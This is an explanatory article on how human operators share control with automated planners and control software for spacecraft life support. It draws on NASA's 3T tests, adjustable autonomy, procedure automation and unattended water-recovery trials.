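# Keeping Human Operators in the Loop of Automated Planners for Life Support

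## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop?

A life support system supplies breathable air and drinkable water and removes waste in a closed habitat such as a spacecraft. Software can run much of the equipment by opening valves, starting pumps, correcting routine faults and drawing up a schedule for the days ahead. People still have to fit spare parts, deal with failures the software can't fix, and overrule it when it is wrong. Engineers say that a person is "in the loop" when that person has a working role in controlling the system. The phrase covers very different arrangements, from a controller who sends every command by hand to an on-call engineer who is asleep at home with a pager and only nominally in the loop.

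Which arrangement is good enough depends on how the equipment works and on how quickly a fault in it becomes dangerous.

### What the equipment does, and how long a fault can wait

The International Space Station recycles both air and water. *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (Chen, Reuland and colleagues, 2025) traces how the machines in the station's American segment depend on one another. One machine removes carbon dioxide from the cabin air, another removes trace contaminants, and cooling units condense the moisture that people breathe out. An electric current splits water into oxygen, which goes into the cabin, and hydrogen. The station vents the hydrogen or, with the right reactor on board, combines it with carbon dioxide to recover some of the water.

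That water comes from urine and condensed breath. A urine processor evaporates urine at low pressure inside a rotating drum and collects the vapour. The distillate then joins the condensed moisture in a second machine, which filters the mixture, removes impurities with an adsorbent bed, oxidises most of what remains in a hot catalytic reactor and adds iodine to keep microbes from growing. Brendan Lutes, a flight controller for these systems, said in an episode of NASA's podcast series *Mission Control* (2025) that the station recovers up to 98% of its water when everything works.

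When machines are this closely linked, a fault in one affects others. Chen and colleagues point out that when a cabin air unit fails in one of the station's modules, controllers must also power down the air-cleaning equipment, because it has no second direct source of airflow.

Some faults leave hours to respond. McCray and Sturtz (2025), in *Using CFD to Predict Inspired CO2 and O2 after Ventilation Shutoff*, simulated a module designed for Gateway, NASA's project for a station near the Moon, with all its fans off. Exhaled carbon dioxide then collects around the person. For one crew member, carbon dioxide pressure at the mouth reached 10 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) after two hours or slightly more. The exposure limits allow one hour above that level, so the crew member has about three hours. A second person nearby cut the time to about 2.4 hours, though McCray and Sturtz ran only one two-person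 case and extrapolated the later part of the curves. Oxygen ran short only after carbon dioxide had passed its limit.

A hole in the hull may leave much less. Tobias and McMillan (2023), in *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions*, give the formula that station crews use for "reserve time", the time until cabin pressure falls to 490 mmHg, where some key equipment stops working. With the leak rate written as a positive number, it is

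reserve time = (current pressure ÷ leak rate) × ln(current pressure ÷ 490)

The calculation uses a logarithm because a leak slows as the pressure behind it drops. At 745 mmHg, with 5 mmHg escaping each minute, the crew would have about 62 minutes. Crew members learn to work this out with a hand gauge, a watch and a printed chart, in case no computer is within reach. Once the calculated time is ten minutes or less, they stop looking for the leak and shut themselves into a volume that holds its pressure.

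Water usually allows more time, since a crew can drink from storage while a processor is down. But in a biological water processor, bacteria break down the waste, and they need feed and oxygen even when the crew can do without fresh water. Regrowing a dead culture takes far longer than restarting a pump, so the tolerable delay depends on how long the bacteria can survive.

### Plans, procedures, anomalies and safing

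Here, a planner is software that chooses tasks to meet goals and assigns them times, resources and performers, who may be people. *Aiding Collaboration Among Humans and Complex Software Agents* (Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 2003) describes a planner that spread work evenly among human and software agents according to what each could do. Actions such as turning valves are carried out by a control agent, software that runs a piece of equipment and reacts to routine faults on its own. NASA's ground tests joined the planner and control agent in a three-tier control architecture.

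A procedure is a list of steps for operating or repairing equipment, written for a person, a machine or both. *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) reproduces the start of a nineteen-page procedure for activating the station's air-cleaning equipment. The operator first pages through displays to find a particular power switch, then presses the button that closes it and checks that the reading has changed to "closed".

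An anomaly is any behaviour of equipment or software that its engineers did not expect. Some anomalies already have a procedure, but for others somebody has to work out what is wrong before anyone can list the steps to fix it.

Safing means automatically putting equipment into a protected state after a fault. A sensor in the station's oxygen generator checks for hydrogen in the oxygen line, because the two gases can explode when mixed. If it detects any, a controller shuts the generator down and nitrogen flushes the lines. After a rapid leak, according to Tobias and McMillan, station software closes every valve that leads overboard, stops the fans, cuts off incoming gas where it can and powers down equipment that low pressure might damage.

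Safing gives operators time to respond, but it doesn't repair the fault. It can even create a new time limit, because carbon dioxide begins to build up around each crew member when the fans are off. Somebody must then decide what to do next. When astronauts first tried out the urine processor in November 2008, an alarm they believed to be false interrupted them one day, and the next day the machine ran for about two hours and shut itself down. Scientific American's *Space station urine recycling system still on the fritz* reported that the crews were left wondering what to do with it.

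### Five jobs for a person

"In the loop" can refer to at least five jobs, and a person may hold one of them without the others.

People can help to build the plan, or approve it before it takes effect. For the space station, people do nearly all of this work themselves. Kelly Goodyear, an operations planner, explained in another episode of NASA's *Mission Control* (2025) that teams on Earth begin each timeline at least six months before a mission. They schedule science, maintenance and visiting spacecraft around one another, then adjust the timeline as tasks run fast or slow. With planning software, people might only set goals and approve or reject plans.

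People also carry out tasks in the plan, and much of the station's resilience depends on this. The main backup for its ventilation and cooling equipment is a spare part and a crew member with time to install it. Chen and colleagues count one spare cabin fan and one spare water separator of the relevant types in orbit. Software receives no automatic confirmation that a person has done a manual task, such as tightening a bolt, so it has to infer this from sensor data or prompt the person to confirm it.

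Watching the automation is a separate job from carrying out tasks in its plan. Someone who changes a filter at ten o'clock because the schedule lists it is taking part in the plan but may not know what the control agent is doing. To watch the automation, a person has to follow the state of the equipment closely enough to notice when something is going wrong, even if no alarm has gone off.

People also handle problems that the automation cannot. These problems arise at irregular times and require diagnosis and often physical work. Martin and colleagues add less dramatic reasons people return to software that mostly runs by itself, such as changing its goals, maintaining the hardware and taking advantage of an opportunity.

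Finally, a person may take over. Kortenkamp and colleagues proposed marking each step of a procedure as manual, automatic or "consent", where the software sends a command only after a person approves it. An operator could choose the setting just before the procedure ran, within limits fixed beforehand. If the operator took a step by hand, the software would still check that the conditions for starting it were safe. Such designs are called adjustable autonomy, because control of a task can pass between person and software without anyone shutting the software down. Without something like it, an operator who takes over may have to switch off the automation and do all of its routine work while handling a fault.

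### Watching and being on call

The third job is watching. Under continuous watching, somebody sits in front of the displays at every hour. A weaker arrangement is unattended operation, in which nobody watches the displays but someone is on call. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes control software that ran a water recovery system on the ground, day and night, for sixteen months.

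Being on call is safe only if there is enough time to detect the fault, alert the right person, and have that person reach the equipment (or a terminal that can command it) and act. Schreckenghost and Bonasso (2006) mention that engineers supporting automated life support tests at NASA's Johnson Space Center had taken up to ten hours to respond to an anomaly. That delay may be tolerable in a laboratory with drinking water in the taps, but it would be more than three times as long as the simulated module would allow with its fans off.

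### Who runs life support on the space station

The International Space Station relies on continuous monitoring, mostly from Houston. In 2007 Kortenkamp and colleagues described life support hardware controlled mainly from the ground. Controllers followed procedures typed in Microsoft Word and entered thousands of commands a year by hand. Crew members could have performed most of these procedures, but ground controllers did so whenever possible.

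Brown, Toon and colleagues (2026), in *International Space Station as a Testbed for Exploration Environmental Control*, call the station fully operational and describe its use for testing life support equipment meant for deep space. In November 2026 the Expedition 75 crew was busy with microbiology and spacesuit maintenance, according to Garcia (2026), in *Microbiology, Spacesuits, and Cargo Mission Preps Keep Crew Busy*. The detailed accounts of who sends commands date from 2025 and show much the same division as in 2007. The station can use readings from its air analyser to control oxygen injection automatically, but Chen and colleagues write that ground control typically manages it. Lutes's console in mission control has two supporting teams one floor up, an analyst who tracks water and air, and a second position that can also send commands to the station. Controllers work three shifts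 a day, with less of this support at night.

In an emergency, the crew leads the response and mission control drops its routine work to support them, reversing their usual roles. The station may be out of radio contact when a fire or leak begins, so the crew must be able to finish its first actions without help from Earth. In a real case in June 2026, astronauts briefly took shelter as leaks on the station worsened. Turner (2026) said in *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* that the episode complicated plans to keep the station flying until at least 2032.

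### Why not watch everything, or automate everything?

Controllers in Houston can watch a system constantly, but a small crew cannot spare the time. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the working time of more than four people on forty-hour weeks. Astronauts' days are already scheduled in five-minute blocks, and faults take time from that schedule even when mission control does most of the work. During one bad week, when the station had a crew of six, ground controllers resolved every problem with established procedures, and recovery still took more than 15 hours of crew time away from research, according to Spaceflight101's *Maintenance Work on Tap for Space Station Crew*. Controllers can help less when the crew is farther from Earth. A radio signal can take over twenty minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes just as long, so controllers on Earth could not manage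 a fast fault there however closely they watched.

*Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, argues for automation because software does not tire, works on fresher data than a distant controller has, and frees the crew to explore. It also explains that mission managers had mostly refused to fly the more ambitious kind because its decisions are hard to inspect and nobody can test it in every situation it may meet. The paper gives the example of Remote Agent, an experimental control program that NASA put in partial charge of the Deep Space One probe for two weeks when little was at stake. During the flight, a timing error between parts of the program, of a sort that ordinary testing tends to miss, halted one of its main components.

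A fault in the controlling software is awkward because that software would normally respond to faults. Better testing reduces the number of such faults, and there are published methods for it. But testing cannot show that none are left, and it does not remove the need for physical repairs, such as fitting a new fan. Most serious designs therefore lie between full automation and full manual control, with software doing the routine work and people available to step in.

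### Real and nominal oversight

An arrangement can look sound but fail the "within reach" condition. Oversight is nominal when a person is formally responsible but cannot in practice notice or change what the software does. *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* (Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, 2004) gives a small, well-documented case from a water laboratory at Johnson Space Center.

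In earlier tests there, one engineer had first responsibility for problems. He kept the data displays open in his office, and when he was elsewhere during the day he tried to check them every four hours. He was on call overnight, but there was no automatic alert, so he would be called only if somebody else happened to notice a problem.

The group then installed software that could page the responsible engineer, and bought a single pager, which the engineers handed over when the duty changed. The first anomaly came at about 5:30 one morning, when the system lost communication. The pager's battery had failed, so neither the engineer on duty nor his backup learned of the problem until they arrived at work and logged in. Both had the skill and authority to deal with it, and the duty roster had no gap, but for those hours they oversaw the system in name only. The group concluded that every role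 needed its own pager and that critical alerts should go out by more than one channel.

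## How do a planner and people share control of the same equipment?

The water laboratory where the pager battery failed used a control architecture called 3T, short for "three-tier". Engineers at Johnson Space Center first built it for robots and later adapted it to life support. 3T divides control among three programs that run at the same time but at different speeds. A person can instruct any of the three programs or do its work by hand. The main accounts of how well this arrangement worked come from the people who built it.

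### The three tiers

The top tier is the planner, whose goals might include keeping the crew supplied with oxygen and burning solid waste every four days. It uses hierarchical task planning, breaking each goal into subgoals and each subgoal into smaller tasks until the next tier can carry out every task. The group at Johnson used the Adversarial Planner, which the research organisation MITRE had developed for military planning, but did not need its optional model of an enemy's plans. *Activity Planning for Long Duration Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2000) explains that the group chose the program because it could monitor a plan under way and repair it quickly.

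The middle tier is the sequencer, which turns a planned task into ordered steps according to the current state of the equipment. It draws on a library of short programs, which can each include a test for success, a time limit and one or more methods. Bonasso and colleagues reproduce the program for turning a valve in a water processor. If the valve is already in the right position, the program ends successfully without sending a command. Otherwise it sends the command and waits for a sensor reading to confirm the new position. If no confirmation arrives within the time limit, the step fails.

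Longer programs combine such steps. One flushes concentrated waste water out of a filter. Before it turns the main valve to the flushing position, it starts the feed pump, stops the recirculation pump and sets a valve to relieve downstream pressure. The sequencer uses this method only when the filter has reached the flushing stage and its outlet leads to the next machine.

The bottom tier, the skill manager, runs the control loops. Each loop reads sensors and adjusts a device to hold a quantity steady. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (1998), give the example of a loop that adds acid or base to hold a set pH. The sequencer can change the set value, and the loop then works towards the new one.

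For life support, the control loops work on a time scale of about one second, the sequencer about 30 seconds, and the planner a few minutes (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson, *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy*, 2005). The slower tiers also work with coarser descriptions. A control loop handles one device, the sequencer handles groups of devices, and the planner handles whole procedures and the stocks of water and oxygen they use or produce. A pump that is running dry therefore needs a response from the faster tiers, because it may be ruined before the planner produces a new plan.

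Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (2002), trace how a command passes through the tiers:

1. A person sets the goals, and the planner builds a list of tasks in time order.
2. When a task falls due, the planner passes it to the sequencer.
3. The sequencer breaks the task into single actions and passes them to the skill manager, which sends the commands to the hardware.
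4. Sensor readings confirm the effects of those commands, and the sequencer records the new state of the equipment in its memory.
5. The planner reads that record to determine whether the task has succeeded, and updates the plan.

### How the tiers respond to failure

Each tier has to detect when its own method has stopped working. A control loop that can no longer hold its target value reports this to the sequencer, which tries another method. Dorais and colleagues describe a sequencer that turns on a heater to warm a chamber and, if the temperature does not rise, turns on a second heater. If no alternatives are left, the sequencer puts the equipment in a safe state, and the planner can build a new plan around whatever still works.

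The tiers may also lose contact with one another, so the designers gave each tier a safe action to take. In the water system the group ran later, a skill manager put its equipment into a protected state after five minutes without a message from the sequencer.

This scheme depends on the software interpreting readings correctly. During the 1997 test described below, engineers discovered that somebody had installed a flow controller with its signals reversed, so that 1 meant no flow and 0 meant flow. The software could not work around the mistake until a person had recognised it. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues report in *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space* that the team left the device in place and wrote a control procedure that allowed for the reversal.

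### The 1997 gas-transfer test

3T had its first extended run on life support equipment in autumn 1997. Four people lived in a sealed chamber at Johnson Space Center for 91 days. Wheat in a second sealed chamber turned carbon dioxide into enough oxygen for one of them, and conventional machines regenerated the air for the other three. An incinerator burned the crew's solid waste, which used oxygen and gave off more carbon dioxide for the wheat. The control software moved the gases between the crew's chamber, the wheat, an airlock and several tanks.

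The planner had to coordinate two cycles of different lengths. In the shorter one, the wheat supplied oxygen to the crew for two days. On the third day the oxygen went into a tank for the incinerator, and on the fourth the incinerator's exhaust circulated over the wheat, which removed the carbon dioxide. The longer cycle followed the wheat's life of about 90 days. A plant's oxygen output varies by a factor of two over that time, so the team sowed the wheat in four batches roughly 20 days apart to keep the total steady. Seeds germinated in the airlock, which also held incinerator exhaust that could harm young plants, so the planner had to schedule these uses so that they did not overlap.

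A control loop can hold the oxygen in a chamber at a set level, but it cannot plan ahead by storing oxygen today for an incineration due tomorrow. The planner looked ahead and chose a strategy, such as storing oxygen instead of sending it to the crew. The sequencer then chose the steps to carry out that strategy, so the planner did not operate the valves itself.

The group's experience only partly supports the common belief, described by Jones (2019) in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*, that tightly linked recycling equipment needs a supervisory control system above the individual machines. The group's later water system did most of its work without automated planning, because each of its four processors could react to the water it received. The case for a planner is stronger where jobs compete for the same airlock or tank, or where someone must prepare for them days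 ahead.

The 1997 plan scheduled people to sow and harvest, and the software notified a test engineer when a manual task was due. The software also needed information that no sensor supplied. Before using some stored gas, it prompted an engineer for the result of a contamination test, and the plan could not continue until the engineer entered one. The next step was to vent the gas if it was contaminated or use it if it was clean.

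A person's presence could also restrict the software. When someone was in the plant chamber, the planner signaled the sequencer, which stopped removing oxygen from the chamber and injecting carbon dioxide. The wheat could do without extra carbon dioxide for the length of a harvest, and the person inside was safer without it. But this protection depends on accurate information about where people are. If that information comes only from the plan, someone who enters early or stays late may not be protected.

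### How many staff hours it needed

The software ran day and night from 6 October to 19 December 1997. Its developers give the length of the run as 73 days in one account and 74 in another.

In earlier tests, engineers staffed the control console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. The gas-transfer software typically needed six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. With an incineration every four days and a harvest about every twenty, the total works out at 18 to 20 hours a week, around a sixth of the earlier figure.

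The saving was real, but the comparison overstates what the software achieved. Gas transfer was only one part of the life support equipment, and other parts still had no automation. Bonasso and colleagues recall that, because of those parts, the test teams had never had to hand over control completely. Test rules also allowed engineers to monitor and command the gas system only from the control room, where its alarms sounded. According to Dorais and colleagues, crew members spent roughly an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, with engineers on the ground to help them at any hour. The test therefore showed that the software needed less attention, but not that it could safely run with nobody on duty.

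People spent some of the remaining hours on jobs that better connections between computers would have eliminated. Engineers moved data logs to a central machine by hand three times a week. The incinerator's software shut down between burns, so somebody had to start it and reconnect its data each time. Other work would be harder to automate. Sensors drifted, and nobody had a reliable rule for when to calibrate them. Nutrient leaching killed some of the wheat, so people planted extra crops and corrected the nutrient balance by hand.

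The developers had expected to step in. Thronesbery and Schreckenghost (1998), in *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software*, call the approach "management by exception", in which software handles routine monitoring and people keep enough flexibility to deal with anything outside the routine. *Interactive Simulation-Based Testing of Product Gas Transfer Integrated Monitoring and Control Software* (1998) describes how the team had also checked the sequencer against a simulation of the chambers, pumps and tanks. A simulation can expose faulty sequences, but it can prepare the software for problems such as leaching nutrients or a miswired controller only if it includes them.

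People also took over from the software for reasons other than faults. *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* (Schreckenghost, 1999) lists novel operations, missing instruments, safety, and an engineer's preference for a different tactic. During the test, for instance, the team had an unplanned chance to try new control methods for a fan in the plant chamber. Because the software allowed partial manual control, they could run the experiment without shutting everything else down.

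### Building the plan together

In 1997, people's role in the plan was mostly to carry out tasks. Three years later, in the paper on activity planning, Schreckenghost and colleagues argued that people should also help write the plan. At the time, flight controllers built Space Shuttle plans by hand with scheduling tools, months before a mission, and then set aside eight hours a day during the flight for replanning. A crew far from Earth could not rely on flight controllers to do this. Planning software could do much of the work, but the researchers argued against leaving all of it to the software.

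One reason to keep people involved is that they can adapt to situations nobody foresaw, while a planner can only use what someone has written into it. If a new plan requires different goals or looser constraints, a person should check that the change does not endanger the crew or the mission. According to the paper, a crew that helps build ordinary plans should also be better prepared to change one in a hurry. People who spend months in a small habitat also benefit psychologically from having some control over their own days.

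The paper proposes that a person should be able to:

- put off a goal and keep it for a later plan
- change a value in a constraint when the usual one does not fit
- set when a task starts or stops, within the window that the planner allows
- choose the order of tasks that could run in parallel
- assign a qualified person or machine to an activity, or rule one out
- change how much of a resource the planner counts as available
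- state preferences about the finished plan

Moving a task within its permitted window should leave the plan valid, but changing a constraint, or entering more oxygen than the tank holds, can produce a plan that looks valid and is dangerous. The paper limits the damage by applying such changes to one plan only, without altering the planner's permanent knowledge. It urges caution about letting users edit that knowledge, because mistakes in space are so serious. But if the planner's usual value is wrong, somebody has to correct it in every new plan until an engineer changes the underlying model.

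Dorais and colleagues describe a cycle in which the crew states goals and preferences and the planner produces a plan. The crew then looks at where tasks compete for a resource or break a constraint, decides what to give up, and sends the changes back to the planner. The cycle repeats until the plan is acceptable.

The cycle breaks down if the software reports only that it could not find a plan. Suppose a harvest and an incineration both need the airlock and the planner can't fit them into the same week. To decide what to give up, the crew has to know which goals the planner could meet and which it could not. The paper also recommends showing the activities the planner chose, those it rejected, and the reason for each rejection. People should be able to inspect even a partly finished plan, since they may be able to complete it.

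Replanning during the mission calls for a different sort of explanation because people are already working to the old plan. The software should tell them that the plan has changed, what triggered the change, and which activities are different. Otherwise, an astronaut might keep preparing for a task that the planner has moved or given to someone else.

According to the paper, people may be unable to help with replanning during critical activities, such as spacewalks, and events may move so far from the plan that updating it makes sense only afterwards. The paper therefore proposes preparing contingency plans. Planners would assume a serious failure in advance and work out which activities could still save most of the mission's objectives. Most planning programs of the time could not handle several plans at once, so the group was writing additional software to store and compare them. The comparison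 could cover crew and robot workload, resource use and production, and how many of the crew's preferences each plan satisfied.

All this was a design argument, made when the project to build the software had only just begun. The paper does not measure whether crews can review a machine-made plan faster than they could write one. That probably depends on the planner's explanations. If checking why the planner rejected an option takes as long as planning by hand, the crew will either lose the time the planner was meant to save or stop checking.

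### Taking over part of the system

A plan can assign a valve to a person, but the control software may still have a target for that valve. If an engineer closes the valve by hand while the software's current task requires it to be open, the software may open it again. Adjustable autonomy has to prevent this without a shutdown.

The 1997 system avoided the conflict by sending manual commands through the control software, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active. An engineer could switch off automatic control of oxygen transfer alone, reroute the gas manually, and then restore automatic control. A person could also take over a whole tier, either replacing the planner by choosing the strategy or replacing the sequencer by ordering the steps. Suspensions ranged from blocking one procedure to halting all automatic commands to a subsystem.

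Monitoring continued in every case because the designers had separated the programs that tracked the equipment's condition from those that controlled it. An engineer working by hand still got warnings, and the software kept an up-to-date record of the engineer's changes, which it needed to resume control safely.

Suspending a few commands may not be enough when an engineer calibrates an oxygen sensor. During calibration the sensor gives falsely high readings. If the software treats them as real, it starts removing oxygen from the chamber, and the true level falls below the acceptable limit, even though the engineer and the software have each worked correctly. Taking the sensor offline before calibration prevents this by keeping the false readings out of the control loop.

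The later water system had a similar problem. Partway through its long test, engineers had to clear its bacteria-lined tubes by hand, which often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. The control team added a "Purge By Staff" button to the main display. Pressing it set a flag in the sequencer's memory and started a twenty-minute timer. While the flag was set, the software still warned of low pressure but took no other action. When the timer ran out, the software removed the flag.

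The timer protects against an engineer who finishes the job and forgets to restore the automatic shutdown. It cannot distinguish a harmless pressure drop from a real leak, so the engineer is the only safeguard during the twenty minutes when the shutdown is off. This makes sense only if someone stays at the equipment and pays attention to the warnings.

### When several people can give commands

The flag worked for one job in one laboratory. A more general solution is needed when several people can command the equipment, perhaps from different places. The group addressed this with a command authorization service. It was part of the Distributed Collaboration and Interaction system, which gave each team member a software assistant.

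To request control, an engineer names the procedure they want to run, and the service works out which subsystems it would affect. If nobody else is commanding those subsystems and no conflicting activity is under way, the engineer gets permission. The service then adjusts the control agent so that it will not interfere. When the engineer releases control, the service restores the agent's previous settings.

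Limiting permission to the affected subsystems lets one person repair a pump while another works on a separate tank and the automation runs everything else. This depends on the software having an accurate model of how the subsystems affect each other. In life support, a change to one machine can soon affect its neighbours, so the software could approve two jobs that interfere if its model misses some of these effects. If the model overstates them, the software would block harmless work and encourage people to look for ways around it.

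If there is a conflict, the service refuses permission and shows the engineer which parts of the system are involved. The engineer can override the refusal in an emergency. This gives a person final authority over the software, but it also lets a mistaken person proceed. There is also a case for letting software override people. Dorais and colleagues include the conditions for such overrides among the things that adjustable autonomy can vary, and give the example of a rover that blocks a harmful command from its driver.

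Neither rule is safe in every situation, since the software may have a false reading and the person may have misunderstood the fault. As a middle course, another of the group's designs included a program to detect when someone had taken an action that might harm the life support equipment. This seems better for most errors, because the person can reconsider and still go ahead. It offers little protection against actions that do immediate damage, and for those a preset block may be worth the loss of freedom.

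The authorization service was tested much less than the gas-transfer software. When the group took its collaboration system to the water laboratory, the system's planned functions there were notices, schedules and logs. These can help people coordinate, but using them does not test whether an engineer in a hurry would understand a refusal or use the override well.

### Procedures that either a person or software can run

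The same group later proposed building the choice between manual and automatic control into the procedures themselves by marking each step as manual, automatic or "consent". This also required adding information to the procedures, because those written for people leave out much that software needs.

Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, explain that written space station procedures omit information that software needs. Where a procedure sends a person to a display, software needs the identifier of the exact command or sensor reading. It also needs the reason for the order of the steps. The order may be required, as when one valve must close before another opens, or it may just make the procedure easier to learn. Flight controllers learn the difference in training, but the written procedure does not record it.

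The group therefore extended NASA's format for storing procedures into the Procedure Representation Language. It records the conditions that must hold before a step starts and the evidence that the step has finished. Procedure writers also mark whether a step must be manual, must be automatic or may be either, according to flight rules and the available instruments. The operator's setting can apply to a whole procedure, a step or a single instruction, and an instruction without its own setting uses the setting of the step that contains it.

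Because the procedure contains both the manual and automatic methods from the start, NASA can certify them together. An operator can later switch a step from manual to automatic without changing the procedure, so NASA does not need to certify it again. A cautious team can therefore start with every step manual and automate one at a time. However, the operator has to choose before the procedure runs, whereas engineers in the 1997 test could change the level of control while the software was running. If the operator refuses consent for a step, the software abandons the whole procedure and the operator must decide how to continue.

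The group tried this on a detailed simulation of the space station's power system. A switch tripped unexpectedly and cut the power to everything that depended on it. The procedure for this fault is to look for the cause and close the switch again if that is safe. They ran the procedure once with every step manual and once with eight of the sixteen steps automatic, and it worked both times. The second run seemed quicker, mostly because nobody had to find the right display before checking a reading or sending a command.

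Two runs of one fault are enough to show that a person and a program can use the same written procedure. They give little evidence of how much time this would save, and the group calls its own evidence on speed anecdotal. They also don't show how well an operator follows a procedure in which half of the steps happen automatically.

### PRIDE and the CASE architecture

TRACLabs, the company where several of 3T's developers worked, built these ideas into PRIDE, a system for writing and running procedures. In 2018 PRIDE became part of a larger design called CASE, a "cognitive architecture for space exploration". Bonasso, Hart and colleagues describe it in *CASE* as a software agent for crews too far from Earth to work closely with mission control.

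CASE keeps the layers of 3T but changes what lies between the planner and the hardware. The smallest task in a plan is now a PRIDE procedure, which may combine manual and automatic steps, so a crew member can read the same instructions that the software is carrying out. In 3T, the sequencer's library held programs in a specialist language, which an engineer could change while the system ran but few astronauts could have followed. When a procedure ends, PRIDE reports success or failure to the planner, which can replan after a failure or an unexpected success.

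The developers demonstrated CASE on a simulated planetary base with a crew of six, solar panels, batteries, rovers and life support equipment. A user chose the tasks and assigned people to them, and the planner arranged the work in a timeline. One crew member powered the habitat and started its cooling system while another charged a rover and supervised its journey. A third connected power to the carbon dioxide remover, but only a fourth crew member was qualified to turn it on. The planner kept that task for the qualified person and did not release it until the power was connected.

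A person could also take control in the middle of a procedure. A robot turned the switches on the base's power panel, and if it had trouble grasping one, the procedure paused at a manual step. A crew member used a screen to adjust the position of the robot's grip and marked the step complete, and the robot carried on. The crew could type questions to the system in ordinary English. When someone asked where "the rover" was, the program replied that there were two and asked which one the person meant.

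CASE includes a program that restarts other programs when they stop, in an order that respects their dependencies. In the demonstration, it restored the planner, the procedure software and the shared store of information about the base. But only PRIDE kept a record of what had happened before the computer failure, so the demonstration had to start over. On a real base, the restored planner might try to start life support equipment that was already running. The activation procedure would then fail, and the planner would abandon the plan with no way to recover.

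The same group had already dealt with much of this problem in the water laboratory. The sequencer there saved the state of the equipment every 30 seconds and resumed from the last record after a shutdown. Its valve program counted a valve already in position as a success. CASE's developers intended to save the state regularly throughout the new system. The new system's activation procedures would also have to count equipment already running as a success. Otherwise, a crew member would have to correct the planner's record after a restart.

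## How well has life support run unattended?

The best evidence comes from the water laboratory at Johnson Space Center, where 3T controlled an integrated water recovery system, mostly unattended, from January 2001 to April 2002. The engineers who built the software published a frank account of what went wrong, much of it at night, and of how the laboratory's staff reacted.

### The water recovery test

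Volunteers supplied urine and used water from showers and hand-washing, and the team added prepared solutions to stand in for the moisture a crew breathes out. The mixture passed through four subsystems. In the first, a biological water processor, bacteria removed organic compounds and ammonia. A reverse osmosis unit then pushed the water at high pressure through membranes that held back inorganic compounds. This left a concentrated brine, and an evaporator recovered more water from it by blowing hot air across a soaked wick. Finally, a post-processor removed the remaining traces with ion exchange beds and ultraviolet lamps. Together, the subsystems had more than 200 sensors and actuators.

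The team restarted the main test in March 2001 with smaller ion exchange beds, because the original ones were lasting too long, and finished it on 25 December. Bonasso and colleagues report that the control software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75%. Their target was 95%, set partly to get the water engineers used to the idea of leaving the laboratory. They put the downtime at about six hours a month, but 84 hours over 282 days is about nine hours a month.

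A control engineer on a duty roster checked the system every six hours, including weekends, over a dial-up connection or on a web page. For security reasons, the engineer could only view the system remotely, so someone had to be in the laboratory to restart a subsystem.

Engineers supplied most of the top-level control instead of the automated planner, which had worked at that level in the 1997 gas-transfer test. They decided, for example, whether the system should process waste for two people or four, and how often the software should clean the reverse osmosis membranes. They first set the cleaning to once every eight processing cycles, and needed more than a week and a half of trials to settle on every four. The test showed that a sequencer and control loops could run for months with little attention, but it provides much less evidence about planners.

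People kept changing the software too. The rules for emptying one evaporator tank began with two methods, but engineers had to rewrite both and add five more after they connected the evaporator to the other machines. They could install changes while the system was running, once the water team had agreed to them at a weekly meeting. *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) describes an overall shift from constant watching and frequent commands to occasional intervention. People still calibrated sensors and changed filters by hand.

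The 98.75% figure also describes only the control software. Hardware failures halted the water system about twenty-five times during the test, and the building lost power five or six times.

The system coped with many stoppages because the four machines were only loosely connected. If high pressure shut down the reverse osmosis unit, the evaporator received no more brine and went into standby. The post-processor did the same when its water supply ran out. As water rose in a tank at the outlet of the biological processor, a control loop slowed the feed pump until it stopped.

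### Failures between the last check and the morning

The worst failures happened between the last check of the day, at about 11 p.m., and the arrival of staff early the next morning. In spring 2000, before the main test, the team was running only the biological processor and the reverse osmosis unit. A failing power supply made the control computers reset, and each reset stopped the pumps, cutting off the bacteria's feed water.

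The bacteria could survive only five or six hours without feed, about as long as the laboratory stood empty. Staff came in to find the colonies dead, and regrowing them after the first failure took two weeks. The on-call arrangement was too slow for this equipment, even with a reliable person on call.

During the main test, corrupted data caused a different kind of failure about every six weeks. A faulty packet stopped the sequencer, so it no longer read its incoming messages. The messages piled up in the communications server, which crashed after about an hour. The crash brought down the skill manager for each machine, and the pumps and valves stayed at the last settings they had received.

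Those settings caused damage twice. In one case, a pump was emptying a tank of condensed water when the software failed. The pump drained the tank and pushed air into the ion exchange beds, which staff had to repack by hand. In the other, the biological processor's feed pump happened to be running slowly. The reverse osmosis unit drew out water faster than the feed pump replaced it, then sucked air into its membranes at high pressure and ruined them.

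The engineers responded by giving each skill manager a watchdog timer that put its machine into a protected state if the sequencer sent nothing for five minutes. For example, the evaporator's skill manager turned off the heaters and the condensate pump, and the biological processor's turned off the pumps that moved water in and out. The displays also warned users that the sequencer had lost contact. The timers, installed soon after the March restart, protected the equipment from network failures for the rest of the test.

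The timers worked because each machine's protection no longer depended on the program that had failed. But a watchdog timer detects only missing messages, so it will not trigger if a sequencer keeps sending them while working from a false reading. People also still had to find out why the sequencer had stopped and fix it.

Other faults developed too slowly for a short trial to reveal. Some devices took a few seconds longer to start as they aged, so the software recorded a failed step when they were only slow. Every program the group installed failed to release small amounts of memory after using them, and the effects of these leaks appeared only after weeks of running. The engineers needed about six months to become good at telling hardware faults from software faults. By then they had seen pressure sensors, flow meters and a blower wear out, and they eventually replaced almost every computer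 in the control system.

### How the staff lost trust in the software

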